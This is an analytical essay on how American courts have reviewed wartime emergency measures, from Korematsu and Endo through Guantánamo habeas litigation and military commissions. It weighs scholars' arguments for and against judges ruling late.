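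In 1945 the Yale law professor Eugene Rostow called Jackson's dissent "a fascinating and fantastic essay in nihilism" because it condemned the removal but offered no protection against it. The objection has practical force. After a judge set bail for Korematsu in 1942, military police took him to an assembly center anyway. Jackson's remedy would have cleared Korematsu's record but left the army free to hold him. In his 1951 lecture Jackson admitted that his approach "would come close to a suspension of the writ of habeas corpus." He still thought it better than the alternatives, and feared that *Korematsu* would be the most useful precedent for future invasions of liberty in wartime.

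I think the weakest step is the claim that judges can never check a general's claims. Justice Frank Murphy, who also dissented, did so using published documents. He noted that DeWitt's report treated the absence of any sabotage as a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage was coming. To answer the argument that there had been no time to question people individually, he pointed out that British tribunals had examined some 74,000 Germans and Austrians in about six months and interned only 2,000. Judge Metzger had gone further in Hawaii that spring by making officers testify.

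### Mitsuye Endo's two and a half years

Mitsuye Endo, a typist for the state of California, petitioned for habeas corpus in July 1942, asking a court to release her from the army's program. Jackson thought such requests futile. The federal judge in San Francisco took about a year to deny her petition. In the meantime, the government offered to let her leave the camp if she stayed away from the West Coast. Accepting would probably have ended the case, so she refused and remained locked up.

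On December 18, 1944, the day it decided *Korematsu*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Endo. Justice William Douglas wrote that the government had no authority to detain a citizen it conceded was loyal, because neither the president's orders nor the act of Congress behind them provided for such detention. By relying on their wording, the Court again avoided ruling on whether the camps were constitutional. Together the two decisions meant that the army had been entitled to expel Endo from her home but civilian officials could not keep her in a camp afterward.

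The army had announced the end of mass exclusion on December 17, effective at the start of January. The War Department had concluded by that spring that it had no military reason to continue, but Roosevelt put off the change until after the November election. The justices waited too, and on November 28 Douglas complained to Stone that the opinion was at a standstill because officials had told the Court they were considering a change of policy. He pointed out that Endo had not asked for a delay.

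Rossiter's description fits most of Endo's case. She won after almost two and a half years, when the government had already decided to let people go home. About 80,000 people were still in the camps. Her case may have helped bring about that decision, because government lawyers expected to lose and knew that a ruling was close. The announcement and the judgment came so close together that nobody can say how much longer people would have been held without her case.

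### The evidence the government withheld

Korematsu's conviction stood for four decades. In the early 1980s Peter Irons, a legal historian, and Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for a commission Congress set up to study the internment, found records showing that officials had misled the Supreme Court in both main cases.

In *Hirabayashi* the government's lawyers suggested that the army did not have time to examine people one by one before a possible invasion. But DeWitt wrote in his original report that nobody could separate loyal from disloyal Japanese Americans, however much time the army had. War Department officials saw that this contradicted the government's case, had the passage rewritten and ordered the earlier copies burned. Herzig-Yoshinaga found one that had survived.

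In *Korematsu*, DeWitt's report claimed that people on the coast had been signaling to Japanese ships by radio and lights. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated such claims and found nothing to support them. Two Justice Department lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, drafted a footnote telling the justices that the department had information that conflicted with the report. The War Department objected, and the Justice Department replaced the footnote with a vague sentence that gave no such warning.

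Korematsu, Hirabayashi and a third man, Minoru Yasui, used these records to reopen their cases in January 1983. They asked for a writ of coram nobis, which lets a court correct a conviction that rested on a fundamental error even after the defendant has finished the sentence. The government offered to have Korematsu's conviction set aside without any findings about what officials had done. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel vacated the conviction in November 1983, but she also found that the government had knowingly withheld relevant information from the Supreme Court.

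Korematsu was then 64. Patel noted that a trial judge could correct errors of fact but could not overturn the Supreme Court's legal ruling, so the precedent Jackson had worried about stood. The Court disowned it in 2018, in *Trump v. Hawaii*. Hirabayashi waited until September 1987 for an appeals court to vacate both his convictions. In 1984 a court vacated the conviction of Yasui, a lawyer who had spent nine months in jail for breaking the curfew, but it did not make the findings he wanted. He appealed and died in 1986, and the courts dismissed his case as moot.

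These discoveries support Jackson's warning that the majority was relying on DeWitt's word and that his word was unreliable. But they also suggest that the failure was less inevitable than Jackson thought, because the contrary evidence was in government files in Washington and two government lawyers had tried to tell the Court about it. A judge who insisted on testimony in 1942 might well have found it.

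The rulings of the 1980s cleared the three men's names but could not give back their time in custody. The payments to surviving internees came from a law Congress passed in 1988, not from these rulings.

### Guantánamo before Boumediene

The first twenty prisoners from the war in Afghanistan reached the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, on January 11, 2002. The Bush administration chose the base partly because it believed that federal courts had no power over foreigners held there. The military has held 780 prisoners there since, according to Wright (2026) in *24 years after 9/11, 15 Are Still Imprisoned*.

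Lawyers for two British prisoners, Shafiq Rasul and Asif Iqbal, filed the first major challenge in February 2002. The Supreme Court did not rule until June 28, 2004, when it held in *Rasul v. Bush* that the habeas corpus statute covered Guantánamo. Korematsu, by then 84, had filed a brief on the prisoners' side. *Rasul v. Bush Al Odah v. U.S* (2005) contains another argument for them, which cites President Gerald Ford's 1976 proclamation on the internment. Ford asked Americans to resolve that "this kind of action shall never again be repeated." Rasul gained nothing from winning because the government had sent him home in March.

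The Court decided *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* on the same day. The military was holding Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, in a Navy jail without charge. The controlling opinion allowed the government to detain citizens who fought for the enemy, but required it to give them a fair chance to dispute the accusation before a neutral decision-maker. Hamdi never got that hearing. In October the government flew him to Saudi Arabia after he agreed to give up his citizenship.

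*Rasul* established that prisoners could file petitions, but trial judges disagreed about whether the prisoners had any rights to enforce. Meanwhile, the military set up its own panels to review each detention, and at the end of 2005 Congress withdrew the courts' power to hear new habeas petitions from Guantánamo. In June 2006 the justices held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the new law did not affect pending cases. They also held that the military commission set up to try Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions. Within four months Congress had authorized new commissions and barred the pending petitions too.

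In *Boumediene v. Bush*, decided on June 12, 2008, the Supreme Court held five to four that prisoners at Guantanamo had a constitutional right to habeas corpus, and it struck down the 2006 ban on their habeas petitions. Human Rights Watch welcomed the decision as a "landmark victory" in *US Supreme Court Rules Guantanamo Detainees Are Entitled Habeas Corpus* (2008).

About 270 prisoners remained by then. Roughly 500 had already left, and no court had ordered the release of any of them. The government had sent them home or to other countries after its own reviews or negotiations with their governments.

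### Guantánamo after Boumediene

*Boumediene* mattered for some of the detainees still at Guantánamo. Lakhdar Boumediene had been held there since January 2002. Judge Richard Leon had thrown out his petition in 2005, but after the Supreme Court's decision Leon had to look at the evidence. He found that the government's case rested on a single unnamed source, and in November 2008 he ordered the release of Boumediene and four others. Boumediene left for France in May 2009.

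Other prisoners who won their cases waited longer for release. By September 2009, according to Common Dreams (2009), judges had found that 29 prisoners were being held unlawfully, and 20 of them were still at Guantanamo. In May 2010, the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Guantanamo Habeas Scorecard* (2010) listed 36 successful petitions out of 50, and 13 of the prisoners who had won were still in custody.

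Seventeen of the prisoners who won their cases were Uighurs, members of a mostly Muslim people from western China. The government admitted that they were not enemy fighters but could not safely send them to China. In October 2008 a judge ordered the government to bring them to the United States. An appeals court reversed that order, holding that judges could not make the government admit foreigners. The Obama administration considered settling a few of them in Virginia but dropped the plan after a hostile public reaction. The last three left for Slovakia in December 2013, more than five years after they had won.

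The appeals court in Washington also made it harder to win. In July 2010 it reversed a ruling for Mohammed al-Adahi, on the ground that the trial judge should have weighed the evidence as a whole instead of piece by piece. *Hearing Habeas*, a study from Seton Hall University's law school, compares the cases before and after that decision. Prisoners won 59 percent of the 34 cases before it and 8 percent of the 12 after. (The study seems to leave out the Uighurs, which would explain why its early success rate is below the Center's.) Twelve cases are not many, and the strongest claims may have come first, but the drop is very steep.

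Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, was the only one of those twelve to win. The appeals court threw out his victory in 2011 and told trial judges to presume that government intelligence reports accurately recorded what prisoners had said. Latif died at Guantánamo in September 2012. Jackson had predicted that courts reviewing military decisions would end up accepting the military's account. The appeals court's rule, which followed six years of litigation in the Supreme Court, moved judges much of the way toward doing so.

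The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Guantanamo Habeas Scorecard* (2012) lists 32 successful habeas petitions that had survived appeal by May 2012. A few prisoners have won since. These wins amount to around 4 percent of everyone the military has held at Guantánamo, while roughly two-thirds left before *Boumediene*. Fifteen men were still at the base in July 2026, according to Crawford's *Guantánamo's "legal black hole" remains US headache* (2026).

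Counting court orders probably understates the effect of the lawsuits. Most of the 500 early departures came after *Rasul*, when officials knew they might have to justify each detention to a judge, and governments sometimes release a prisoner to avoid a ruling. Worthington's *Guantánamo Habeas Results* describes Belkacem Bensayah, who lost in the trial court, had that loss overturned in 2010 and went home in 2013 without a new decision. But the government also had diplomatic reasons to send people home, and the departure figures don't show how many left because of the lawsuits.

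The law professor Aziz Huq tried to measure the effect of the courts' new power in *What good is habeas?* and found that it had "at best a complex, largely indirect, effect on detention policy," as quoted in Lawfare's *An Important New Article By Aziz Huq*. The Lawfare writer disagreed with Huq about much else but had reached nearly the same conclusion.

### The reply, and what the view still explains

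Cole gives the usual reply, that Rossiter counted only the help a ruling gives the people who sued and left out its effect on the next emergency. On that view, Rasul's and Yasui's cases may have been worth bringing even though Rasul was released early and Yasui died.

Cole's argument is a fair answer to Rossiter, but it does not really answer Jackson. Jackson agreed that what judges write in one crisis shapes what governments do in the next. But he expected judges to approve most measures while the danger lasted, so he thought the precedents would mostly be bad. Whether he or Cole is right depends on which rulings later officials and judges followed, and the fates of Korematsu and the Guantánamo prisoners cannot show that.

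The pessimists have a stronger case about the people caught up in the emergency itself. In these cases, prisoners were released mainly when officials were ready to release them, and even a prisoner who won in court usually needed officials' cooperation to get out. A late order could still help a prisoner, as it did Boumediene, but not people who had to give up a home or a business. On May 3, 1942, DeWitt ordered everyone of Japanese descent to leave Korematsu's neighborhood by noon on May 9, which gave families six days to sell or store what they owned. The Supreme Court first ruled on DeWitt's orders more than thirteen months later, and a victory for Hirabayashi would not have canceled those sales.

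## Two defences of late rulings

People who defend late rulings mostly accept Rossiter's description of what happens while an emergency lasts. Cole agrees that courts seldom help the people who sue at the height of a crisis, but he thinks later rulings restrict the next government. William Rehnquist, chief justice from 1986 to 2005, and the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend judges for holding back during a crisis, because they think judges know too little then to overrule the officials trying to end it.

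### Marbury's lost job

Cole's comparison with *Marbury v. Madison* depends on how little the Court asked of the president in 1803. Outgoing President John Adams had made William Marbury a justice of the peace in Washington. Thomas Jefferson's new administration refused to hand over the signed papers, and Marbury sued James Madison, the secretary of state, directly in the Supreme Court. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Marbury had a right to the job, but that the act of Congress letting him start his case in the Supreme Court was unconstitutional, so the Court could not help him. Marshall had claimed the power to strike down legislation, and Jefferson, though reportedly furious, had no order to defy.

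According to Cole, courts often rule against emergency measures once the president has little reason to resist, as they did for Milligan in 1866 and Duncan in 1946, and lawyers can then cite the written opinion in the next war. Cole thinks calling courts useless in emergencies is like calling the Court weak because Marbury never got his job.

The comparison is less encouraging than Cole makes it, because judges can leave a principle unused for half a century and may then use it badly. After 1803 the Court did not strike down another major act of Congress until 1857, when it ruled in *Dred Scott* that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories.

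### Five reasons to look back

Cole first observes that emergency powers outlast emergencies. He notes that the United States has been under one declared emergency or another since 1933, and that by the mid-1970s it had more than 470 emergency laws. Officials keep using such powers after the danger fades, so people keep suing, and a court can rule when everyone is calmer. This is the first of his five reasons for thinking that courts are good at reviewing emergency measures in hindsight. It applies to measures that leave someone with a prison sentence, as in Duncan's case, but not to measures that the government drops in time to make the lawsuit moot.

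His second reason is that judges have to publish their reasoning, which later courts generally follow. Cole admits that lawyers can distinguish a precedent, meaning they argue that the old ruling does not apply because the new case is different. He still thinks precedents rule out some measures, and his best example is the punishment of antiwar speech. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could punish Communist leaders only for urging people to act, not for teaching a doctrine. In 1969, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, it protected even a call to break the law, unless the speaker means to cause lawless action at once and is likely to succeed. Cole concludes that the government could not punish antiwar speech today. But that protection came fifty years after the Court upheld the First World War convictions.

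Judges also make rules case by case, which lets them learn from the early months of an emergency, when officials tend to overreact most. During the Cold War the government prosecuted people for belonging to the Communist Party. In 1961 the Supreme Court required proof that a member specifically intended to further the party's crimes. Over the next few years it applied the same principle to passports, teaching jobs and work in defense plants.

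Cole's fourth reason is that a lawsuit leaves an official record. Korematsu could reopen his case because his lawyers could compare what the government had told the justices with what it knew. This reason is probably the weakest of the five, because Cole concedes that a government could keep such records without a lawsuit, and the documents that mattered most to Korematsu came from the government's own files.

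Cole thinks the most important reason may be judges' independence. Federal judges do not face voters, and they see standing up to officials as part of their job. They also have to decide any claim that is properly before them, while Congress can ignore it. Cole had seen this difference in his own practice, where over about fifteen years he represented thirteen foreigners whom the government tried to detain or deport using secret evidence. Congress had widened the use of such evidence in 1996, and television producers told him the story would not sell because his clients were not citizens. All thirteen eventually went free, but only after going to court. However, the rulings he cites from these cases all predate September 2001, so they are weak evidence of how independent judges are when they are frightened.

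### Public regret

Tushnet thinks the restraint comes mainly from outside the courts, through social learning. During a crisis, officials take harsh measures based on information that nobody else can check. When the information comes out afterward, people realize that officials exaggerated the danger or chose measures that did little to reduce it. The public is more skeptical the next time, and officials attempt less. As evidence, Tushnet points out that after September 11 nobody in government proposed anything on the scale of the Japanese American internment.

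He saw little sign that precedent had this effect. The Bush administration's legal argument for holding citizens as enemy combatants seemed to him indistinguishable from the position the Court had accepted in *Korematsu*. The administration acted more mildly than its lawyers' theories would have allowed, which he attributed to politics. In a footnote he gives an older example from the memoir of Francis Biddle, attorney general during the Second World War. Biddle recalled that his predecessor, Robert Jackson, could not forget the Palmer raids of 1920, in which the Justice Department had rounded up foreign radicals. The Supreme Court had never condemned those raids, so Jackson's caution came from memory rather than case law.

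The title of Tushnet's article, *Defending Korematsu?*, is partly ironic. He defends the decision only as one of the mistakes people learned from. On this view, the country can learn as much from a ruling for the government as from a ruling against it.

Tushnet calls his account "Whig," after the historians who described the past as steady progress, but he has doubts about it. He worries that people may learn to reject a measure only when it is aimed at citizens. The measures that followed September 11 fell almost entirely on foreigners, and Tushnet doubted that some of them violated civil liberties at all. Cole objects strongly. Foreigners cannot vote, so he thinks they are exactly the people whom public regret will not protect.

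### Stone's six crises

Geoffrey Stone, a law professor at the University of Chicago, similarly argues that in six periods, from the threat of war with France in 1798 to Vietnam, the United States restricted civil liberties too harshly and later regretted it. He made this argument in a lecture, then expanded it into a book, *Perilous Times* (2004). Urofsky, in the *Introduction* to the journal issue containing the lecture, calls the Court's own wartime record mixed.

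The earliest of Stone's cases, the Sedition Act of 1798, is the best evidence that regret can work without judges. The act made it a crime to publish false and malicious writing that brought the president or Congress into disrepute. The Adams administration used it only against supporters of the rival party, and all ten cases that went to trial ended in conviction. Vermont voters reelected one of the convicted men, Representative Matthew Lyon, while he was in jail. The act expired in 1801 without a Supreme Court ruling on it. Jefferson pardoned everyone convicted under it, and Congress repaid the fines in 1840.

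Stone nevertheless insists in his lecture that the Supreme Court matters. He says wartime presidents push at the limits where the law is unclear but do not defy settled precedent. As examples, he notes that Lincoln did not propose a Sedition Act, Wilson rejected calls to suspend habeas corpus, and George W. Bush did not call for loyalty oaths. The Lincoln example does not support his claim, because the Court had never ruled on the Sedition Act and so Lincoln had no precedent to respect. Lincoln also had less need of such a law, because his generals were already arresting critics like Vallandigham without one.

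There is also a problem with the sample. Siegel (2005), in *A Prescription for Perilous Times*, a mostly admiring review of the book, notes that Stone studied the six periods in which the government punished its critics. He left out the War of 1812, the Mexican War, the Spanish-American War, Korea and the first Gulf War, when it apparently did not do so on any large scale. The six periods can show that the country often regrets repression, but not that every war produces it. (The book also says that *Milligan* declared Lincoln's suspensions of habeas corpus unconstitutional. The Court condemned the military trial, not the suspensions.)

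### Where Cole and Tushnet part

Cole and Tushnet both think that judges usually give way in a crisis and that the country is very unlikely to intern a whole ethnic group again. Cole even accepts that public condemnation would prevent this without the Court's help. But they disagree about whether a written judgment restrains officials in ways that public regret would not, and therefore about what judges should do during an emergency.

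Tushnet thinks a judgment given during the emergency can do harm. A judge who has to rule on a measure's constitutionality will probably find a way to uphold it, and an exceptional measure then starts to look normal. He would rather officials acted openly outside the Constitution and judges refused to approve what they did. Officials would then understand they had broken the rules, and once the danger passed they should make amends, as Congress did in 1988 with its payments to internees. Tushnet takes this idea from Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu*, though he admits Jackson did not quite say it.

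Cole replies that officials would not cooperate. Government lawyers would first argue that the measure was lawful, and judges would still have to rule on that argument. If the public later forgave an illegal measure, the next official could cite that as an informal precedent. He treats the 1988 payments as an exception that took forty years and came only after courts had thrown out the convictions of Korematsu and the others.

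The dates do not really support Cole on the payments. Congress's commission on the internment recommended them in June 1983, five months before Judge Patel's ruling. Siegel describes a 1971 law that Congress passed largely in reaction to the internment. It forbids the government to detain a citizen without an act of Congress, and Jose Padilla's victory in the New York appeals court in 2003 rested on it. In both cases public regret came before the court ruling, but Padilla still needed a court to apply the 1971 law to him.

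### Judging with hindsight

A judge who rules after a war knows how it ended, but the officials who acted during it did not. Tushnet warns that this knowledge influences the ruling. The United States survived all the crises usually cited, so measures taken out of fear look unnecessary afterward. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows it. A court with this bias could forbid the next government from taking a measure it needs.

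Judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, pushed this objection furthest. Siegel quotes his claim that only hindsight can show which part of a reaction was proper and which was excessive. The judge also asked whether the government wasn't right to err on the side of caution in 1942. Siegel replies that people did tell the difference at the time, including officials whose reports vouched for the loyalty of Japanese Americans.

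Tushnet reaches a conclusion close to Siegel's. When he looks at how officials made their decisions, he finds that some of them nearly always knew that the threat was smaller than they said or that the measure would not work. One of his cases is the Palmer raids, in which the Justice Department made the arrests but only the Labor Department could order a deportation. The Labor Department's acting secretary, Louis Post, was skeptical and required proof that each person knew he belonged to a radical organization and knew of its illegal aims. Post's opponents tried to remove him from office, but he survived because he could show how little evidence the Justice Department had.

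Post reached his conclusions during the panic, without knowing how it would end. This suggests that courts ruling late can limit hindsight bias by asking what evidence officials had when they acted, as Patel did in 1983, and leaving aside how the danger turned out.

### Old rules in new emergencies

Even a sound ruling may not constrain officials in the next emergency. Tushnet calls this problem "fighting the last war." Judges forbid the measures that officials used last time, and officials then respond to a new threat with new measures that the old rulings do not cover.

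The Communist cases are an example. After 1961 the government could no longer jail people merely for joining a group with illegal aims. A 1996 law made it a crime to give "material support" to a foreign organization that the government lists as terrorist, even if the giver meant to support only peaceful work. Cole, who challenged the law in court, considers it a new form of guilt by association. An appeals court had held that the older rulings did not apply because the law punishes support, not membership. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the law six to three, even as applied to people who wanted to teach listed groups how to settle disputes peacefully.

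Stone proposes that the justices use calm times to write clear rules that prosecutors, presidents and later justices cannot easily get around. He thinks vague tests that weigh liberty against security will fail when people are afraid. Tushnet doubts that clear rules would constrain judges in wartime. He argues that a flat ban on torture by the police can work because the judges who make the rule are not the people tempted to break it. But precedents are rules that judges make for themselves, and a judge in wartime will find it almost impossible to ignore the war. That judge may read the rule so that it allows an emergency measure, or decide that wartime has a different rule.

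### Rehnquist's case for waiting

Rehnquist published *All the Laws but One* in 1998, while he was chief justice. The title comes from Lincoln's July 1861 message to Congress, in which he defended his suspension of habeas corpus. Lincoln asked whether he should let all the laws but one go unexecuted, and the government itself fall apart, to avoid violating that one.

In the last chapter of his book, Rehnquist observes that courts have upheld liberty more readily after wars than during them, so perhaps judges should avoid deciding such cases until the war is over. He grants that this would do nothing for the people whose liberty the government had taken. But the law might benefit, because a decision for liberty becomes a precedent for later wars. Rehnquist shares Cole's belief in precedent and uses it as a reason for delay.

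His strongest evidence is a case that the Court decided quickly. In July 1942 a group of German saboteurs asked the justices to stop their trial by military commission. The Court heard argument on July 29 and ruled for the government on July 31. The army executed six of the men in August, and the justices published their reasons in October. That opinion, *Ex parte Quirin*, sharply narrowed what *Milligan* had said about military trials. In his speech *Remarks of Chief Justice William H. Rehnquist*, Rehnquist (2000) recalled that the war was going badly that summer and that civil liberties were not high on anyone's agenda, including the judges'. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who had pressed his colleagues to uphold the commission, later called the ruling "not a happy precedent."

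Garvin (1999), in *Civil Liberties During War*, complains that Rehnquist asks whether judicial restraint in wartime is desirable but never really answers. This is mostly fair. Rehnquist said that Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt would both have put winning the war ahead of obeying the Constitution, and added that this was "not necessarily a condemnation." But he did not want judges to do nothing. According to The New Republic's review of his book, *All the Laws but One*, he recommended that presidents act with the approval of Congress and that judges intervene narrowly.

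Rehnquist's own account of Hawaii shows the limits of the argument for waiting. He said in the speech that martial law was justified just after Pearl Harbor, but that the American victory at Midway in June 1942 all but ended the risk of invasion. Martial law continued for more than two years after that, and the Court did not rule until February 1946, a delay Rehnquist described as "bad news". Even if judges should wait until the danger has passed, they had no need to wait beyond 1943.

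### What judges can know in a crisis

Posner and Vermeule make a harder argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). In ordinary times, they say, judges are fairly good at catching officials' mistakes because most cases resemble earlier ones. In an emergency, the threat is new, much of the evidence is secret, and the government has to act fast. Judges then know least when their mistakes do the most harm, since blocking a necessary measure may lead to deaths. Posner and Vermeule accept that officials also make mistakes and sometimes abuse their powers, but argue that judges would not do better. They conclude that courts should defer heavily to the government while the danger lasts and return to normal review afterward.

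Judge Greenberg had the same worry in 2002, when he told the newspapers' lawyer that people could die if his court opened the deportation hearings. The government's theory was that terrorists could learn from the names alone whom it had found, work out how, and change their behavior. Tushnet thinks the theory may have had real merit, but nobody outside the government could test it, because the evidence for it would also have been secret. Greenberg's court accepted it on October 8. Taylor points out in *Rehnquist and Company Need to Stand Up to Bush* that six weeks earlier another appeals court had ruled in a Michigan case that such hearings must generally be open. Both courts faced the same danger but ruled differently, so the danger cannot have determined the ruling.

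Greenberg's remark also points to a bias. People would have blamed him if he had opened the hearings and an attack had followed, but almost nobody would have known if closed hearings had led to the deportation of someone harmless. Cole notes that officials faced the same incentive after September 11, when another attack would have hurt them far more than locking up thousands of innocent foreigners. A judge in this position will lean toward the government even when its evidence is weak.

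Posner and Vermeule's comparison also assumes that the people making the decision are well informed. Tushnet suggests that a commander like DeWitt might exaggerate because he fears that his superiors would underrate the threat if he reported it accurately. Officials in Washington would then rely on his exaggerated report. A judge who made the commander testify, as Metzger did in Hawaii, could know more than the president.

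### When waiting stops making sense

Judges who wait for a danger to pass could defer for decades if it has no clear end. In March 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the war on terrorism would continue as long as effective terrorist networks operated anywhere in the world. Vice President Dick Cheney had already called the situation "the new normalcy." Tushnet thinks a struggle like this is an ongoing condition, like the war on crime, and that the normal constitutional rules should govern it from the beginning.

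The case for waiting also depends on a court being able to repair the harm later, which is true of an unfinished prison sentence but not of a forced sale. The government can suffer permanent harm too. If an open hearing reveals a suspect's name to people planning an attack, no later order can make it secret again. The choice is fairly easy when only one side risks permanent harm, but much harder when both do.

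### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much one person's lost years should count against a small risk to many strangers, but much of it is about facts. Cole needs examples of officials who wanted to take a measure and held back only because of an earlier ruling. If Tushnet is right, officials will also avoid measures that the public came to regret but no court condemned, and they will feel freer to use a measure that a court has forbidden if the public never minded it.

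The case for waiting depends on whether judges are worse than officials at recognizing an unnecessary measure while the danger lasts. The best evidence would come from emergencies in which judges ruled quickly, especially if the government obeyed and people could see whether anyone died because of the order. The case also depends on how much a court can restore years later, which will differ for a prisoner, a family that sold its farm, and someone the government deported.

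## Whether earlier rulings restrained later governments

Cole's claim is hard to test because officials rarely record the measures they give up, and a measure that nobody proposes leaves no court case. For example, the government did not jail people for opposing the invasion of Iraq in 2003. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* may have prevented such prosecutions, but it is also possible that the public would not have tolerated them, or that officials never wanted them. Tushnet, writing that year, pointed out that the war on terrorism had required little sacrifice from most Americans and, before Iraq, had met little dissent.

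The advice that government lawyers gave before a decision is better evidence. If someone in the government was already pressing for a measure, the advice can show whether an earlier ruling was an obstacle. It can also mislead, because lawyers sometimes look for ways to justify what their superiors have already chosen.

When a court had ruled against a measure, later officials sometimes abandoned it and sometimes repeated it anyway. Often they redesigned it to fall outside the ruling, keeping its purpose but changing the procedure or the people it applied to. Redesign is the hardest result to assess because it can spare some people by shifting the burden to others.

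### Military trials from Reconstruction to 1919

Congress soon repeated the measure that the Court had condemned in *Milligan*. On March 2, 1867, less than three months after the justices published their opinions, it put ten Southern states under generals and let the generals try civilians before military commissions. Supporters had respectable legal arguments. They could cite Chase's opinion in *Milligan*, and even Davis had written about citizens of states that "upheld the authority of the government," which the ten states had not.

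The best evidence for Cole comes from the First World War, because this time officials had a detailed proposal to consider. Charles Warren, an assistant attorney general, had drafted the Espionage Act of 1917, which made it a crime to obstruct military recruiting. He soon decided it was too weak. According to New Politics' *Traitors, Spies and Military Tribunals*, Warren wanted martial law throughout the country and military courts that could execute opponents of the war, arguing that modern warfare had turned the whole country into a zone of operations.

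Attorney General Thomas Gregory asked James Proctor to study the precedents. Proctor relied on *Milligan* and concluded that it was "impossible" to declare martial law when nobody had invaded and the courts were working normally.

Warren then tried to get around the ruling by arguing that Davis had limited martial law but not Congress's power to make rules for fighting a war. On this view, Congress could treat opponents of the war as spies and send them to military courts. Senator George Chamberlain introduced a bill to do this on April 16, 1918, with death as the penalty. Warren had gone behind Gregory's back, and the administration forced him to resign three days later. On April 20 President Wilson wrote publicly that the bill was unconstitutional and would put the country "upon the level of the very people we are fighting," and Chamberlain withdrew it.

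A senior official had wanted the bill and senators had been ready to vote for it, but the lawyers who resisted it cited *Milligan*, a ruling from 1866. The bill also failed for other reasons. Gregory had a strong interest in stopping it because it would have moved the prosecution of dissenters from his department to the army. Wilson did not need it, because juries were already convicting people under the Espionage Act. *Milligan* probably helped keep opponents of the war away from military courts and firing squads, but they still went to prison.

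The army had meanwhile caught an actual spy, Lothar Witzke, whom it arrested at Nogales, Arizona, on February 1, 1918, as he crossed from Mexico on Russian papers in the name of Pablo Waberski. Morgan (1920), in *Court-Martial Jurisdiction over Non-Military Persons under the Articles of War*, reverses his real name and alias, but reports that he had told his two companions, an American agent and a British agent, that he was coming to destroy military property. A military court sentenced Witzke to death, and senior civilian officials urged the president not to confirm the sentence.

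Gregory advised Wilson in 1918 that no military court could constitutionally try a person for acts outside the field of operations, or outside territory under martial law or military control. He based this on *Milligan* and applied it to the prisoner, whom he took for a Russian, as well as to citizens.

Gregory resigned in March 1919, and on December 24 his successor, A. Mitchell Palmer, reversed the advice. By then it was clear that Witzke was German. According to a library record, the Justice Department released Palmer's opinion, *Trial of spy by court martial* (1942), for publication on July 29, 1942, the day the Supreme Court began hearing the case of the German saboteurs. The delay had kept Witzke alive, as it had Milligan. Wilson commuted his sentence in 1920, and he went home to Germany in 1923, although Morgan wrote that he had "most conveniently" died in prison.

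### The saboteurs of 1942

The agents who questioned the eight saboteurs in June 1942 expected a civilian trial. *Military Tribunals* (Fisher 2002) gives two reasons why the administration chose a military tribunal instead. One of the men, George Dasch, had turned himself in and helped the Federal Bureau of Investigation find the others, and he wanted to tell his story in open court. The public believed the bureau had uncovered the plot by itself. Government lawyers also thought a civilian court could give the men only two or three years for conspiracy, and that a charge of attempted sabotage would probably fail because the men had not come close enough to blowing anything up.

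The civilian courts were open, as they had been in Indiana in 1864, and neither reason had much to do with whether they could function. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, expected Attorney General Francis Biddle to fight for a civilian trial, but wrote in his diary that Biddle, "instead of straining every nerve to retain civil jurisdiction," was quite ready to hand the men over. Biddle later recalled how the Palmer raids had troubled his predecessor, but remembering that earlier excess did not make him cautious in this case. President Roosevelt told Biddle that he would not give the prisoners up to a marshal "armed with a writ of habeas corpus," and his proclamation of July 2 tried to close the courts to them altogether.

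The saboteurs' lawyers cited *Milligan* and relied on Gregory's 1918 advice, because agents had arrested the men in New York and Chicago, far from any fighting. The justices rejected the argument without mentioning Gregory. They wrote that Milligan had not belonged to the enemy's armed forces or been associated with them, and that Davis's opinion applied to the facts of that case. One of the saboteurs, Herbert Haupt, claimed American citizenship. The Court said this made no difference, and the army executed him with five of the others.

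Pessimists can fairly say that the precedent did not restrain the first wartime president who seriously challenged it. In the Court's defense, a man who lands from a German submarine with explosives is much more like a soldier than an Indiana lawyer is. The government did not start trying ordinary American civilians before military courts on the mainland, but it tried thousands of them that way in Hawaii.

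### The order of November 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House asked whether the president could use military commissions against the people responsible. The Justice Department answered on November 6 with *Legality of the Use of Military Commissions to Try Terrorists* (2001), which concluded that he could lawfully use them to try even American citizens for violating the laws of war. The opinion argued that the "broad pronouncements" in *Milligan* misstated the Constitution and that *Quirin* had "severely limited" them. It also dismissed Gregory's 1918 opinion as overtaken by *Quirin*.

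The lawyers nevertheless warned of "litigation risks" in trying citizens. *Milligan* left it unclear which acts made a citizen an enemy fighter. Opponents could also argue that *Quirin* covered only citizens who had joined the armed forces of an enemy government, and al-Qaeda had no government. The lawyers thought that trying foreigners "should not raise the same difficulties."

President Bush signed the order a week later. It applied to "certain non-citizens," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism and the Law of War*. The timing suggests that *Milligan* protected citizens from these commissions, but the lawyers had described a risk without telling the president to exclude citizens. A Federalist Society paper treats the limit as Bush's own choice, "not required by the Constitution." He may have made it because trying citizens this way would have been unpopular.

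Whatever his reason, the government had redesigned the measure as Tushnet feared, aiming it at people who could not vote. Davis had written that the Constitution protects "all classes of men, at all times," but by 2001 that protection was, in practice, for citizens. Congress kept the commissions limited to noncitizens when it rewrote the system in 2006, after the Court had ruled against Bush's commissions in *Hamdan*.

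In *Swift Justice Authorization Act* (Philbin, 2002), a Justice Department lawyer advised that Congress could not interfere with the president's rules for military commissions. His office criticized and partly withdrew that advice in January 2009, five days before Bush left office. The withdrawal shows that rulings like *Hamdan* can change what government lawyers are willing to say, though in this case only when the administration had almost no time left to use the power he had claimed for it.

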